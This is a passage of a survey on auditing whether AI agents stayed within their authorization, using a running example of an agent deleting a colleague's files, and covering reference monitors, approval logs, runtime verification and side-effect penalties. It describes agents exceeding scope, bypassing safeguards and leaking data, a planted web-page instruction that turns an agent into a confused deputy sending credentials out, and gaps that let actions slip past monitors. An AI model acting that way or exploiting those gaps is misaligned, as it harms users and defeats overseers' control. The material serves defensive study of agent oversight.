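Privacy rules often restrict purposes instead of actions. US health privacy law, for example, lets a physician open a patient's record for treatment or billing, but not out of curiosity. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) defines an action as being "for" a purpose if it belongs to a plan that achieves the purpose as well as possible and contains nothing superfluous. The action doesn't have to be necessary. If a physician could send a scan to either of two specialists, sending it to one of them is still for diagnosis, even though the other would have served equally well.

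To apply this, an auditor builds a model of the situation, with its possible states, the available actions and the probability of each outcome, and scores how well every action serves the purpose p. The model yields a set B(p) of all the behaviours that an optimal plan without superfluous steps could produce. The log ℓ yields a second set, L(ℓ), of the behaviours that could have left that log. The auditor can conclude that someone broke a rule to act only for p if

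L(ℓ) ∩ B(p) = ∅

Tschantz and colleagues give the example of a physician who may send patients' X-rays out only for treatment, and who sends them to a private practice that he owns. In their model, the X-ray alone settles the diagnosis 90% of the time, and in the other cases the practice's special test succeeds 80% of the time. If the log shows that he sent an X-ray that was already clear, no optimal plan for treatment fits the log, and he has broken the rule. If the X-ray was unclear, sending it fits both a plan for treatment and a plan to earn fees, so the auditor can't tell which one he followed. Audits of this kind can therefore prove a violation of an "only for" rule, but in practice never compliance with one. For a rule against acting for some purpose, such as profit, an audit can prove compliance but not a violation.

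An agent's purpose is a poor guide to its authority. If Alex wanted to free up space, deleting Sam's files served that purpose as well as deleting his own. The plan that frees the most space deletes all five of Sam's files, so under a test based on purpose, the agent's only fault was stopping at two. Both deletions would fail the test if Alex narrowed the purpose to "clear my own old build files", but only because that wording includes the permission list. The test is also too strict about inefficiency. An agent that lists the same folder twice has taken an unnecessary step, but that doesn't by itself mean it exceeded its authorization.

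Purpose is more useful as an extra condition on access that a permission list already allows. In *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015), enforcement requires checking both whether the user may perform the action on that data for the stated purpose and whether the user can achieve that purpose at all. An agent that opens a medical record to arrange a referral but cannot arrange one would fail the second check.

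### Would the principal have refused?

The refusal test comes closest to what principals care about. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) watched 20 computer science students use the agent OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. *Assistant or Actor?* uses the term "delegation regret" for dissatisfaction with an agent that did something its user would not have authorized. Students expressed it when the agent acted without first showing them what it was about to do, even if they rated the result a success. Sending an email to a professor produced the lowest trust, 3.10 on a five-point scale, and the strongest wish for the agent to ask first, 4.65. Checking an assignment before submission had higher stakes but no such effect. *Assistant or Actor?* attributes the difference to the email being both irreversible and visible to someone else. This explanation is plausible but not established, since the study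 had only one task of that kind and 20 participants.

The test has serious faults as a definition. Suppose one of Alex's 15 files turns out to contain results he needed. He would have refused to delete it had he remembered, but he did authorize the deletion, and the agent isn't to blame for his forgetting. The test can also excuse actions the user never authorized. The user whose agent deleted her promotional emails might well have agreed if the agent had asked, but it didn't ask, so she never gave permission. Alex's willingness to sacrifice Sam's files wouldn't authorize their deletion either, because he had no authority over them to give the agent.

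What principals object to is nevertheless good evidence of which violations a definition has to cover. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities. With the help of a language model they found 6,623 descriptions of an agent handling delegated work in a way its user didn't expect, and sorted them into 23 categories. Several of the categories concern authorization:

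| Category | What the agent did | Share of reported failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction violation | Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Execution deviation | Departed from the expected or agreed course | 11.5% |
| Unsanctioned scope expansion | Took on work outside the task | 7.5% |
| Under-escalation | Took a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |
| Exposure of information | Disclosed data beyond the authorized bounds | 2.5% |
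| Security circumvention | Bypassed or disabled a safeguard | 1.3% |
| Role boundary violation | Made changes when its role was to plan or advise | 0.8% |
| Unsanctioned delegation | Started needless sub-agents or gave them too much access | 0.6% |

Under-escalation, where an agent fails to ask before acting when it should, is hard to capture in any list of effects. If Alex tells the agent to ask before each deletion, it is authorized to delete one of his own files only after he approves. A permission list can handle this only if its entries include conditions, such as "delete this file, after approval".

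The percentages are shares of complaints and are a poor measure of how often agents fail. People post about what annoys or alarms them, and many of the communities are about coding. Mittal and colleagues also asked 73 experienced users which failures they had met, and their answers were unrelated to the ranking on Reddit. Only 1 of the 14 people asked about exposure of information had experienced it, which may be because it is rare or because it is hard to notice. Across the categories, participants expected more severe failures to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61), which is a reason not to rely on users' complaints to find violations.

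### Effects that spread, add up or arrive late

All the definitions so far assume that someone can list a run's effects. Some effects are hard to list because they pass through other programs or people. One request in *Task Success Is Not Enough* is to move a review meeting to 11am. The meeting includes outside partners, and agents that sent them new invitations went beyond the request, even though it seems to involve only one change to one calendar entry. Alex's agent changed one setting, and whatever the nightly job then does to other people's data is a result of that change.

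Disclosures are easy to overlook because they may not change any stored files. The agents in *ClawsBench* (2026), a test in simulated workspaces, forwarded internal financial figures to outsiders and shared entire Google Drive folders without looking at the contents. Some removed the budget figures from an email but still sent it to an unauthorized recipient. An agent can also exceed its authorization just by reading. One agent in AuthorizationBench had to find a quarterly target in its workspace. It listed running processes and environment variables, searched the user's home directory and opened a private finance file there, stopping only when it ran out of steps. Comparing the files before and after would reveal almost none of this.

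Permitted effects can also combine into a forbidden one. Suppose an agent may publish a team's total pay but not any individual's pay. It publishes the March total, then Sam leaves and nothing else changes, and it publishes the April total. Anyone can then subtract the April total from the March total to find Sam's pay. Computing E \ A finds no violation, because both publications belong to A. This check is sound only if every combination of permitted effects is also permitted. Otherwise, the authorization has to describe acceptable combinations or limit totals, as a monthly budget does for purchases that are individually allowed. The check can also miss repetition. The formula in *Task Success Is Not Enough* treats the writes as a set, so fifty copies of an authorized reply would match the same entry as one.

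Other effects appear only after the run, such as when the nightly job starts or someone opens a shared link. Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase is intact right after the action, and by the time it falls off the end, the agent has stopped acting. To account for such delayed effects, they project two futures in which the agent does nothing more, one from the state after the action and one from the state without it, and compare them at every later step. Alex could similarly run the nightly job twice in an isolated copy of the server, once with the old setting and once with the new one.

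### Where does responsibility stop?

Nobody would attribute every distant consequence of an action to the agent. One limit is whether the agent caused the change. On a shared server, other people also make changes during the run, so comparing the final state with the starting state attributes too much to the agent. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a conveyor belt that carries sushi to a hungry customer. The sushi disappears during the run, but the customer would have eaten it whatever the agent did. They discuss two better states to compare against, the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing at all and the one that would have resulted if it had done everything except its latest action.

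An auditor learns more from comparing each action than from comparing only the end of the run. If the agent deletes one of Sam's files and later puts back a copy, the end of the run looks the same as if it had never acted, and only the action-by-action comparison shows two unauthorized changes. Neither comparison should be used to excuse an unauthorized action, though. If a scheduled clean-up would have removed Sam's files an hour later, the server ends up the same with or without the agent, but the agent still deleted them without permission.

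When other people are involved, causation alone is too broad a test of which effects count as the agent's. If a colleague reads the agent's message in the team channel and decides to delete his own build files, the message is one cause of the deletion, but the decision was his. Foreseeability is a better limit. If a calendar notifies attendees whenever a meeting moves, an agent with access to the tool's description can foresee the notifications, so they count as its effects. The results of another person's free choice usually don't count, unless the agent's action was likely or intended to prompt that choice, as with a false tip to the police.

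An effect can fall outside the authorized scope even if the agent could not have foreseen it. Whether the agent is at fault depends on whether the effect was foreseeable. Alex needs to know about a broken nightly job in either case, because he has to repair it. The auditor should therefore record the effect and, separately, what the agent had seen that would have led a careful person to expect it. In the `make clean` example, the file that defined the command was in the workspace, and the agent could have read it first.

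Whether an action can be reversed doesn't affect whether the agent had permission to take it, only what happens next. Sam loses less if a backup exists, but the agent was no more entitled to delete his files. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) proposes building reversal into the grant by attaching to each permission an action that compensates for its use. The idea comes from sagas in database design, where every step of a long transaction has a matching step that undoes it. A permission to delete files could require keeping a copy for 30 days, but no comparable step can undo a disclosure.

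The same paper warns against judging a system only by the violations it prevents. In its example, a user asks an assistant to secure a flat, and the letting agency's agent demands the user's complete bank history and biometric ID. The security monitor detects the overreach and halts everything. This is a success by the usual standards, but the user bears the financial loss without getting the chance to weigh it against disclosing the data.

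### Why a large impact is not a violation

Before language models acted as agents, researchers tried to avoid lists altogether by measuring how much an agent disturbs its surroundings. They worked with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximise a numerical reward, and subtracted a penalty for impact:

total reward = r − β · d(current state; baseline state)

Here r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the current state has departed from the baseline, and β sets the weight of the penalty. A crude choice of d asks only whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. It gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, so after the first vase the agent has no reason to be careful. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which averages the loss over all possible states:

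d = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

The sum runs over every state s in the set S. R(x; s) measures how easily the agent can reach s from x. In the simplest version, it is 1 if s is reachable and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a state of Alex's server is just a record of which of the 20 files exist, and nobody can restore a deleted file. There are 2²⁰ states, about a million, and all of them are reachable while every file exists. Deleting Alex's 15 files leaves 2⁵ = 32 reachable states, so d is 0.99997, almost the maximum. Deleting only Sam's two files leaves a quarter of the states reachable, so d is 0.75. The deletions Alex asked for therefore score higher than the ones nobody authorized. If a backup makes every file recoverable, both scores fall to 0 in this version. Reading the credentials scores 0 with or without a backup.

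Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalised the approach as attainable utility preservation. Instead of states, they consider a set of auxiliary goals and ask how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve each of them, compared with doing nothing (∅):

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the reward for goal i that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then pursues that goal as well as it can. Dividing the penalty by the sum of Qᵢ(s, ∅) puts it on a common scale, and a weight λ determines how much of it to subtract from the task reward.

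Because the penalty uses an absolute value, it counts gains in ability as much as losses. Relative reachability ignores gains, so it would not penalise an agent for disabling its own off-switch, which leaves the agent able to do more than it could if someone switched it off. Counting gains is the more interesting feature for an auditor, because a stolen password is also a gain in ability. The penalty would include that gain, provided the model included the accounts the password opens.

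Turner and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds, where an agent had to reach a goal without side effects such as pushing a crate into a corner from which it could not be retrieved. As few as five randomly chosen auxiliary goals were enough to make the agent avoid such side effects. But the version that learned without a model of its environment failed the off-switch test, because the shutdown came one step too late to count in the comparison with doing nothing. In the researchers' simplified example, staying switched on is the only auxiliary goal, and disabling the switch incurs a penalty of 1 before scaling. A comparison with being shut down would instead give a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor that discounts later rewards, which is 250 if γ is 0.996.

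Better forecasts can fix that failure, but the penalty would still measure impact rather than permission. Krakovna and colleagues want an agent to walk around a vase but to break eggs when someone has asked for an omelette. Under their formula, the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty for breaking the eggs, while the few seconds saved by walking through the vase are worth less than the penalty for breaking it. If the reward were large enough, the formula would have the agent break the vase too. Authorization doesn't depend on the size of the benefit, since Alex's agent would not have been entitled to delete Sam's files however much space that freed for Alex.

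## What must a reference monitor see?

Once Alex and his auditor agree on what counts as a violation, they need evidence of what the agent did. An obvious place to collect it is a checkpoint that every action has to pass.

The idea is older than AI agents. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, even if some of them wrote their own programs. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed building such a system around a reference monitor. Whenever a running program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor compares the attempt with what the program's user may do. It also checks the kind of access, so permission to read a file doesn't let a program write to it. Anderson set three requirements:

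- The monitor is always invoked, even when the operating system itself makes the access. This requirement is now usually called complete mediation.
- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test, so that they can establish that it is correct. Operating systems of the time ran to 100,000 instructions or more, and Anderson considered it virtually impossible to validate a whole one.

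*Causality Laundering* (2026) applies the same requirements to a proxy, a program that sits between the language model's software and the server that provides its tools. The proxy runs in a separate process that the agent can't modify and applies four layers of fixed rules that people can test one at a time. It mediates every tool call only if the agent has no other path to the tools, which depends on how the proxy is installed.

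The automatic checkers in coding agents fall well short of this standard. When Ji and colleagues tested Claude Code's auto mode, it never examined file edits inside the project, so it was not always invoked. Its verdicts come from a language model and varied when Yang and colleagues repeated the same actions, so it is hard to see how anyone could establish that the checker is correct.

### Complete mediation and complete records

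Complete mediation matters because auditors often use a log to show that something did not happen. Unless every route to a payroll file passes through the monitor, the lack of a log entry for that file doesn't show that the agent left it alone. For instance, a proxy in front of outside tools records nothing when the agent opens the file with the harness's built-in editor. The auditor therefore has to list the agent's possible routes to the file before drawing any conclusion from a missing entry.

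Even when every tool call goes through the monitor, the log may leave out most of the effects. Anderson's monitor checks each access by each running program, while a monitor in an agent harness usually checks the model's tool calls. A monitor of this kind would have logged both calls that Alex's agent made, but not the script's own 19 effects, because the script's accesses didn't go through it.

A monitor can work below the level of tool calls, closer to an action's effects. The one in *Kairos* (2026) works at the host computer's input and output layer, and a log of system calls can record a script's file accesses. The rest of this section covers monitors that work on tool calls, because at that level the harness can link an action to its request, approval and principal.

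### A tool call passes the monitor

*Agentic Security* (2026) gives a procedure for monitoring agents that test computer systems for weaknesses. The monitor logs the request and its time, then checks that the target is in scope and that the session has time left. It then rejects arguments that hide a second target, runs the tool with a deadline, and logs a digest of the result, which is a short code computed from the result that can later be used to check whether a saved copy is genuine.

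With a few additions, the same path for Alex's script would leave these entries:

| Point | What the monitor should log | What the entry establishes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request | Tool, full arguments, time, principal, sources of the arguments | The agent asked to run the script |
| Decision | Allowed or refused, rule and permission used, any approval | The monitor judged the request to be within the rules |
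| Dispatch | Exact call sent, time, how often this approval has been used | The harness started the script |
| Return | Result or its digest, duration, any error | The script ended and reported something |

Logging each request before checking it also records refused requests. In the procedure from *Agentic Security*, a refusal produces no further entry, so the log shows a request without a result. A harness that crashes while a tool is running would leave the same trace, but the tool may already have changed something. Separate entries for the decision and the dispatch distinguish the two cases.

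The decision entry should also name the permission that the monitor used. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes an agent that may delete object A once and object B once, under separate permissions. Someone then extends B's permission to cover A. The agent can now delete A twice, once under each permission. A log that contains only "allowed" doesn't show why the second deletion went through.

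The value of such details depends on what goes wrong. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) compared several kinds of log on 240 runs, half of them with an injected fault, such as a replayed approval or a user's constraint lost when the context was compacted. A log of only tool calls caught 16.7% of the faults. A log that also recorded approvals, the sources of text and changes to the model's context caught 98.3%, and neither log produced false alarms on the normal runs. The extra fields were designed to expose these kinds of fault, so the difference would probably be smaller on an ordinary mix of failures.

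None of the four entries records an effect. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) proves that in its framework each decision adds exactly one entry to the log and that earlier entries never change. This guarantee is useful, but it covers decisions, so a log can satisfy it even when a permitted tool deletes the wrong files.

### From an allowed request to an authorized effect

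A monitor that can only allow or refuse has to decide before the effect exists, so it judges a description of the action. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, state what has to be true of that description:

Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a)

Here a is the action and S is the state in which it runs, including the agent, its tools and their settings. Req(a) is the set of effects that the monitor takes the request to involve, and Eff(S, a) is the set of effects that the action really has. If the monitor allows only requests for which Req(a) lies within the authorized set A, the two conditions combine:

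Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ A

Every effect is then authorized, provided that mediation is complete and the agent can't alter the monitor.

Suppose the monitor treats the call to run Alex's script as a request to delete his 15 build files. Req(a) then has 15 members, all authorized, so the monitor allows the call. Eff(S, a) has 19 members: those 15 deletions, the deletions of Sam's two files, the reading of the credentials and the change to the nightly job. The condition fails because of the last four, which are the violations Alex cares about. The monitor applied its rule correctly, and its log shows nothing wrong with the request it allowed.

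The condition mentions the state because the same call can have different effects in different states, as with `make clean`.

The condition can be made to hold by enlarging Req(a) or shrinking Eff(S, a). To enlarge Req(a), the monitor could assume that a script may do anything Alex's account can do, but then Req(a) would extend beyond A and the monitor would have to refuse almost every script. To shrink Eff(S, a), someone could run the script where it can reach only the 15 files. If nobody did either, an auditor needs evidence from outside the monitor's log to test the condition afterwards, because the log contains Req(a) but not Eff(S, a).

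Zhang and Zhang also construct a case in which the monitor's information is out of date. A user permits an agent to edit code and run tests locally. The harness then loads a new network service without notifying the monitor, and the agent runs the tests with their output directed to that service. The monitor still treats each such request as a local test and allows it, so every run sends more data off the machine.

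*Agenra* gives a simpler example, from a monitor whose core has machine-checked proofs. Each tool has a registration that lists its effects, and the monitor checks those effects against what the user and the application permit. Shivakumar and colleagues registered a batch tool with fewer effects than it performs. The monitor admitted the call, and the tool carried out a deletion that its registration didn't list. The proofs still hold, because they assume that tools do only what their registrations list. The registration is therefore part of the evidence, and an auditor needs to check it against the tool's behaviour.

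Approval records have similar omissions. In *Agent Approval Laundering*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) matched 111 approval records with evidence of what the approved commands did. They grouped effects into six broad classes, including starting a process, touching a file and using the network. In 40 pairs, the record left out at least one class of effect that occurred. For example, one record described a command to install software packages only as starting a process, but the installation also wrote a file to the workspace. General knowledge of what such commands do would have filled the gaps in 23 of the 40 records, and reading the project's configuration files would have filled them in another 4.

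These counts show that approval records can be incomplete, not that 40 approvals were abused. Most of the pairs came from staged tests, though 10 of the 11 runs on real projects also had a gap. The evidence did not establish in any of the 40 cases both that someone had approved that exact content and that the approved command had caused the missing effect. A developer who approves an installation presumably expects it to write files. But the classes are too broad to catch some violations. A record that listed "file" for Alex's script would count as covering the deletion of Sam's files as well as Alex's.

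Zhang, Xia and colleagues predicted effects before approval and added them to the records of 17 further workflows, which reduced the number of missing effects from 10 to 3. But the policy they tested required another approval in 17 of 18 cases, and people who already accept nearly every prompt are unlikely to read the extra ones carefully.

### The confused deputy

Even if the monitor knows every effect in advance, it can allow an action for the wrong person. A confused deputy is a program that has legitimate rights and uses them on behalf of someone who lacks them. Zhang and Zhang, who take the term from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, say that a privileged component resembles a confused deputy whenever it acts on instructions from an untrusted source.

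Suppose an outsider can't read the credentials on Alex's server but can edit a web page that Alex's agent will read. The outsider adds a line telling agents to include the credentials in their next message to a support address. Alex's agent is allowed to read the credentials and send messages, so a monitor that checks only those rights allows both actions. The log records Alex's agent using Alex's rights, and Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a) holds for each action.

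Anderson required a program to have no more access than the user it runs for, which stops a user from using a system program to gain greater access. This doesn't help here, because the agent is running for Alex and only the instruction came from someone else. The monitor would need information about where the instruction, or at least the content of the action, came from.

*Agenra* can require a call's argument to come from a particular earlier step. In one of its tasks, an agent may send a colleague the public part of a private report. The original policy required the text to be public but didn't specify which step had to produce it. When Shivakumar and colleagues replayed calls that agents had proposed, this policy allowed five messages whose text came from elsewhere. A new rule required the text to come from the filter that removes private fields. It blocked all five messages and still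 allowed every legitimate order of steps. But the rule checks only the last step the text came from, so an attacker's text passes if the agent first runs it through the filter.

The harness has to record these origins itself. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which one planted line of text defeated a simple origin check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. Linking each result to the call that produced it, instead of trusting the source stated in the text, prevented this.

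An agent that works for two people can also combine their rights. Suppose Alex lets it read his private files and Sam lets it write to a public folder. Copying one of Alex's files into that folder needs both permissions, but neither person authorized it. Zhang and Zhang would have the monitor assign every action to exactly one grant, which would block the copy. But if the agent reads the file in one action and writes its contents in another, each action fits a single grant and the monitor allows both. To catch this, the monitor has to track the information from one action to the next.

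### Does the action follow the approval?

A person's approval doesn't show what the agent then did, although it looks like the best evidence in the log because someone considered the particular action. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents followed people's decisions by comparing each decision with the call the model generated, the call the software dispatched, and the actual effect. They looked for approved actions that never happened and rejected actions that did.

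| What they tested | Approved work left undone | Rejected work carried out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three models handling retail requests | 7 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| The agent framework CrewAI, resuming after a pause | 336 of 672 | 0 of 672 |
| Public workflows for the automation tool n8n | not measured | 4 of 59 |

The models' seven failures had several causes. In one case, the user approved two cancellations, but the model carried out only one and asked again about the other. Some pauses were reasonable, such as when a model found a price difference and stopped for the user to confirm it.

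CrewAI stored the approval but didn't put the approved step back in its queue after certain kinds of pause. A repaired copy completed all 672 approved actions. Google's agent framework had a related fault. When approvals for two parallel cancellations arrived in one reply, it carried out only one of the cancellations.

The four n8n failures are the most serious for an audit of scope. Three workflows requested a decision, then sent a customer a reply, queued a video and published a social media post without checking the answer. The fourth followed its rejection branch, but that branch set the item's status to "Approved". All four contained an approval step, so a reviewer who checked only for that step would have passed them.

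Deng and colleagues chose cases likely to cause trouble, and the CrewAI runs are variations on 42 proposed actions, so the counts don't estimate how often approvals fail in practice. They do show that an auditor can't infer effects from an approval log, which is only evidence of decisions. An auditor who treated every "approved" entry in the CrewAI record as a completed action would have counted 336 effects that never occurred. In n8n, the auditor would have missed all four violations by assuming that every "rejected" action had been prevented.

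An action may violate the user's instructions even when the log shows a matching approval before it. In another framework, Agno, a user approved a bank transfer on the condition that a reserve remained in the account. Another payment then used up part of the money, but the transfer still went ahead in all four trials with each model. In another test, the user withdrew approval for one transfer and approved a different one, but the software executed the old transfer before it processed the new message. The log would contain an approval for each of these transfers, with the same amount and recipient. To find the violations, an auditor needs the conditions attached to the approval, any later decision by the user, and the state of the account when the transfer ran.

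The auditor also needs to know how many times the agent used each approval. Shah and Kathrotia describe how an agent that retries a step or resumes after a crash can use the same approval several times, even when every attempt carries a fresh single-use token.

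## Which rules can be checked on a record of actions?

To find out whether an agent used one approval for several transfers, an auditor has to compare log entries and their order. Runtime verification, a branch of computer science, automates this kind of check. Someone writes a rule about sequences of events in a formal language, software turns the rule into a program called a monitor, and the monitor reads the events of one run and returns a verdict.

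In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart distinguish online monitoring, which checks a run in progress, from offline monitoring, which checks a recorded run. Both determine whether the trace w belongs to L(φ), the set of all traces that satisfy the rule φ. Model checking, a related technique, determines whether every possible run of a system satisfies the rule, which requires a precise description of the system. Nobody has such a description of a language model. A monitor needs only the trace, but its result applies only to the run that produced that trace.

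### Three rules on the shared server

Each event in a trace has a name and some data, such as deleted(f) for the deletion of file f. Temporal logic combines events with operators that refer to time. The operator □ means "at every point in the trace", ◆ means "at some earlier point" and ◇ means "at some later point". With ∀ for "every", Alex could write three rules:

- Ownership rule, every deleted file belongs to Alex: □ ∀f (deleted(f) → belongs(f, Alex))
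- Approval rule, every team message follows an approval of that message: □ ∀m (posted(m) → ◆ approved(m))
- Reporting rule, the agent reports every deletion to Alex before the run ends: □ ∀f (deleted(f) → ◇ reported(f))

The monitors for these rules need to store different information. The ownership monitor stores only whether a violation has occurred, provided that each deletion entry names the file's owner. The harness should record the owner before the deletion, because it may be impossible to look up afterwards. The approval monitor stores a list of the messages Alex has approved, and the reporting monitor stores a list of the files the agent has deleted but not yet reported.

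Bauer and colleagues use three verdicts. A rule is false if no continuation of the trace could satisfy it, true if every continuation would, and inconclusive otherwise. Suppose the trace records every effect, Alex approved no message, and the agent's closing message lists his 15 files but not Sam's two. Reading the trace from the top gives these verdicts:

| Events | Ownership rule | Approval rule | Reporting rule |
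| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent deletes 9 of Alex's files | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive, 9 unreported |
| Agent deletes one of Sam's files | false | inconclusive | inconclusive, 10 unreported |
| Agent deletes Alex's other 6 files and Sam's second | false | inconclusive | inconclusive, 17 unreported |
| Agent reads the credentials and changes the nightly job | false | inconclusive | inconclusive, 17 unreported |
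| Agent posts to the team channel | false | false | inconclusive, 17 unreported |
| Agent sends Alex its closing message | false | false | inconclusive, 2 unreported |
| Run ends | false | false | false |

The ownership monitor detects the violation at the tenth deletion, and nothing the agent does later can change that verdict. If the agent had deleted only Alex's files, the verdict would have stayed inconclusive for the whole run, since the agent might still have deleted one of Sam's next.

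The reporting rule can't be judged met or broken until the run ends. Before then, the agent may still report a deletion it hasn't yet reported, and an agent that has reported every deletion may delete another file. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) handles such rules in the same way. An outstanding duty stays pending during the session and becomes a failure only if the session ends without the required response.

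An auditor working afterwards can therefore check rules that a live monitor cannot yet settle. But the auditor must know that the run has ended. If the trace stops after the script, the agent may have reported the deletions later, or the harness may have crashed. An explicit end-of-run entry distinguishes a completed run from these cases, and it should come only after any sub-agents have finished too.

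None of the three rules covers credentials or scheduled jobs, so the monitors miss two of the effects Alex would object to. He could catch both with a permission list, which is also a rule about traces. It requires every effect to belong to the permitted set A, so each effect can be checked on its own. Temporal logic is useful when an effect is permitted or forbidden depending on what happened before or after it.

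### Adding data values and time limits

The approval rule accepts a message that Alex approved a month ago, and fifty copies of a message he approved once. Metric first-order temporal logic, or MFOTL, can exclude the month-old approval. "Metric" means its operators can have time limits. "First-order" refers to statements about every file or every message, which the three rules already use.

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, give the example of a rule that an agent may export data only if someone consented within the previous 24 hours. The monitor looks for violations, so it receives the rule in negative form:

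export(o) ∧ ¬ ◆[0, 24 h] consent(o)

They ran this rule through MonPoly, an existing monitor for MFOTL, on a short log they made up. The log contained a consent at hour 0, exports of the same object at hours 12 and 48, a new consent at hour 50, and another export at hour 60. MonPoly flagged only the export at hour 48. All three exports are the same action, so a check of each call alone would have to allow all of them or none.

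MonPoly can also count events. Another rule flags the third use of a device within six hours. Alex could catch the fifty copies with a rule that the agent never post a message more times than he has approved it.

### What a monitor can enforce by halting the agent

Only some of these rules can also be used to stop an agent before it breaks them. Some mechanisms, such as reference monitors and firewalls, watch a program's steps and halt it when it is about to violate a policy. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider proved that these mechanisms can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some "bad thing" never happens.

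The proof derives three conditions on the policy from the mechanism's limits. The mechanism observes only one run, so the policy must be one that each run satisfies or breaks on its own. It has no information about future steps, so if it must halt the program after certain steps, the policy has to exclude every longer run that begins with those steps. It also has to act after a finite number of steps, so every forbidden run must contain a point at which the violation is already complete. A policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property.

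Schneider's example is a policy that a program may not send anything after reading a file. The monitor has two states, "no file read" and "file read". Reading a file moves the monitor to the second state, where it halts the program if it tries to send anything.

Alex's ownership and approval rules are safety properties. A monitor could have halted the agent just before it deleted Sam's first file or posted to the channel. The reporting rule isn't a safety property, because a later report can always repair an incomplete run. Halting the agent would prevent it from making the missing reports.

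Schneider also notes that the converse of his theorem fails, because such mechanisms cannot enforce some safety properties. Suppose Alex requires the agent to report each deletion within ten minutes. This is a safety property, because no later action can undo a missed deadline. But a monitor cannot stop time from passing, and halting the agent after nine minutes doesn't produce a report. An auditor can easily check whether the agent met the deadline if the trace has reliable times.

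The theorem covers only mechanisms that watch an agent and halt it. A harness that could also act for the agent might send the missing report itself. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks each proposed tool call against formal rules and has the model generate another if the first would break one. Agent-C also supports rules that require one call to be followed by another, such as closing every file the agent opens. If the model tries to finish with a file still open, Agent-C ends the run with an error marker. Agent-C guarantees compliance only for runs that end normally, so an auditor still has to look at the others.

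On τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without restrictions followed the formal rules in 93% of retail tasks and 70% of airline tasks. When simulated users in the retail setting pushed for something forbidden, it followed the rules in only 24% of tasks. With Agent-C, all three figures rose to 100%. Agent-C's design nearly guarantees this result because it lets through only calls that satisfy the rules, so the result doesn't show whether the rules capture the policy.

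*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) checks a proposed call against every rule that the trace so far can settle, and checks rules about what must eventually happen after the run is complete. Xiao and colleagues prove that a finished trace violates a safety rule exactly when a live monitor would have found the violation during the run, as long as the rule's assumptions about the agent's surroundings hold.

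### Rules that need more than one run

Suppose Alex adds a rule that nothing the agent posts may depend on the credentials it read. The trace shows that the agent read the credentials and later posted "Clean-up finished". If it would have posted the same words whatever the credentials were, it disclosed nothing about them. Alex can't tell this from the trace alone, because it doesn't show what the agent would have posted if the credentials had been different.

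*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) distinguishes trace properties, which are rules that each run satisfies or breaks on its own, from hyperproperties, which are rules about a whole set of runs. In one of its examples, a system outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing unpredictably among the three. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so it satisfies a policy that possible outputs must not depend on the secret. A second system always outputs the secret bit, which breaks the policy. But every run of the second system is also a possible run of the first. If the secret is 1 and the log shows the output 1, an auditor with only that log can't tell which system produced it.

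A stricter policy called observational determinism is easier to test. It requires that any two runs that look the same to an outsider at the start also look the same afterwards. Alex could run the agent in two copies of the server that differ only in the credentials, and compare the messages. A difference would show that the policy is broken, but matching messages wouldn't prove that it holds, because a third set of credentials might produce a different message.

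Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the two messages may differ even if the credentials had no influence. To account for this, Alex would have to fix the random choices, or run the agent many times in each copy and compare how often each message appears.

Ordinary temporal logic can't express these comparisons because its formulas refer to one run at a time. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, by Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, extends it with statements about several runs at once. Checking some simpler rules also requires several runs. If Alex requires the agent to ask before deleting in at least 99% of its runs, a single trace can't show whether it does.

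In practice, an auditor often replaces a rule about information flow with a stricter rule about single runs, such as Schneider's ban on sending after reading. This ban can cause false alarms, because it would flag the message to the team channel even if its wording were harmless. A single trace can also be strong evidence of a disclosure. For example, a 40-character key from the credentials file would be unlikely to appear in the message by coincidence.

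### When two histories leave the same record

Even a rule about a single run is uncheckable if the record lacks the facts it depends on. *Cordon* presents a system that holds back an agent's effects until it has checked the whole task. To explain why checks on individual calls fall short, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) model what any checking mechanism M can see as a projection π of the full history. Suppose H is a history that violates the authorization, H′ is one that doesn't, and

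π(H) = π(H′)

M receives the same input for H and H′, so it cannot distinguish them. Flagging both raises a false alarm on H′, and passing both misses the violation in H.

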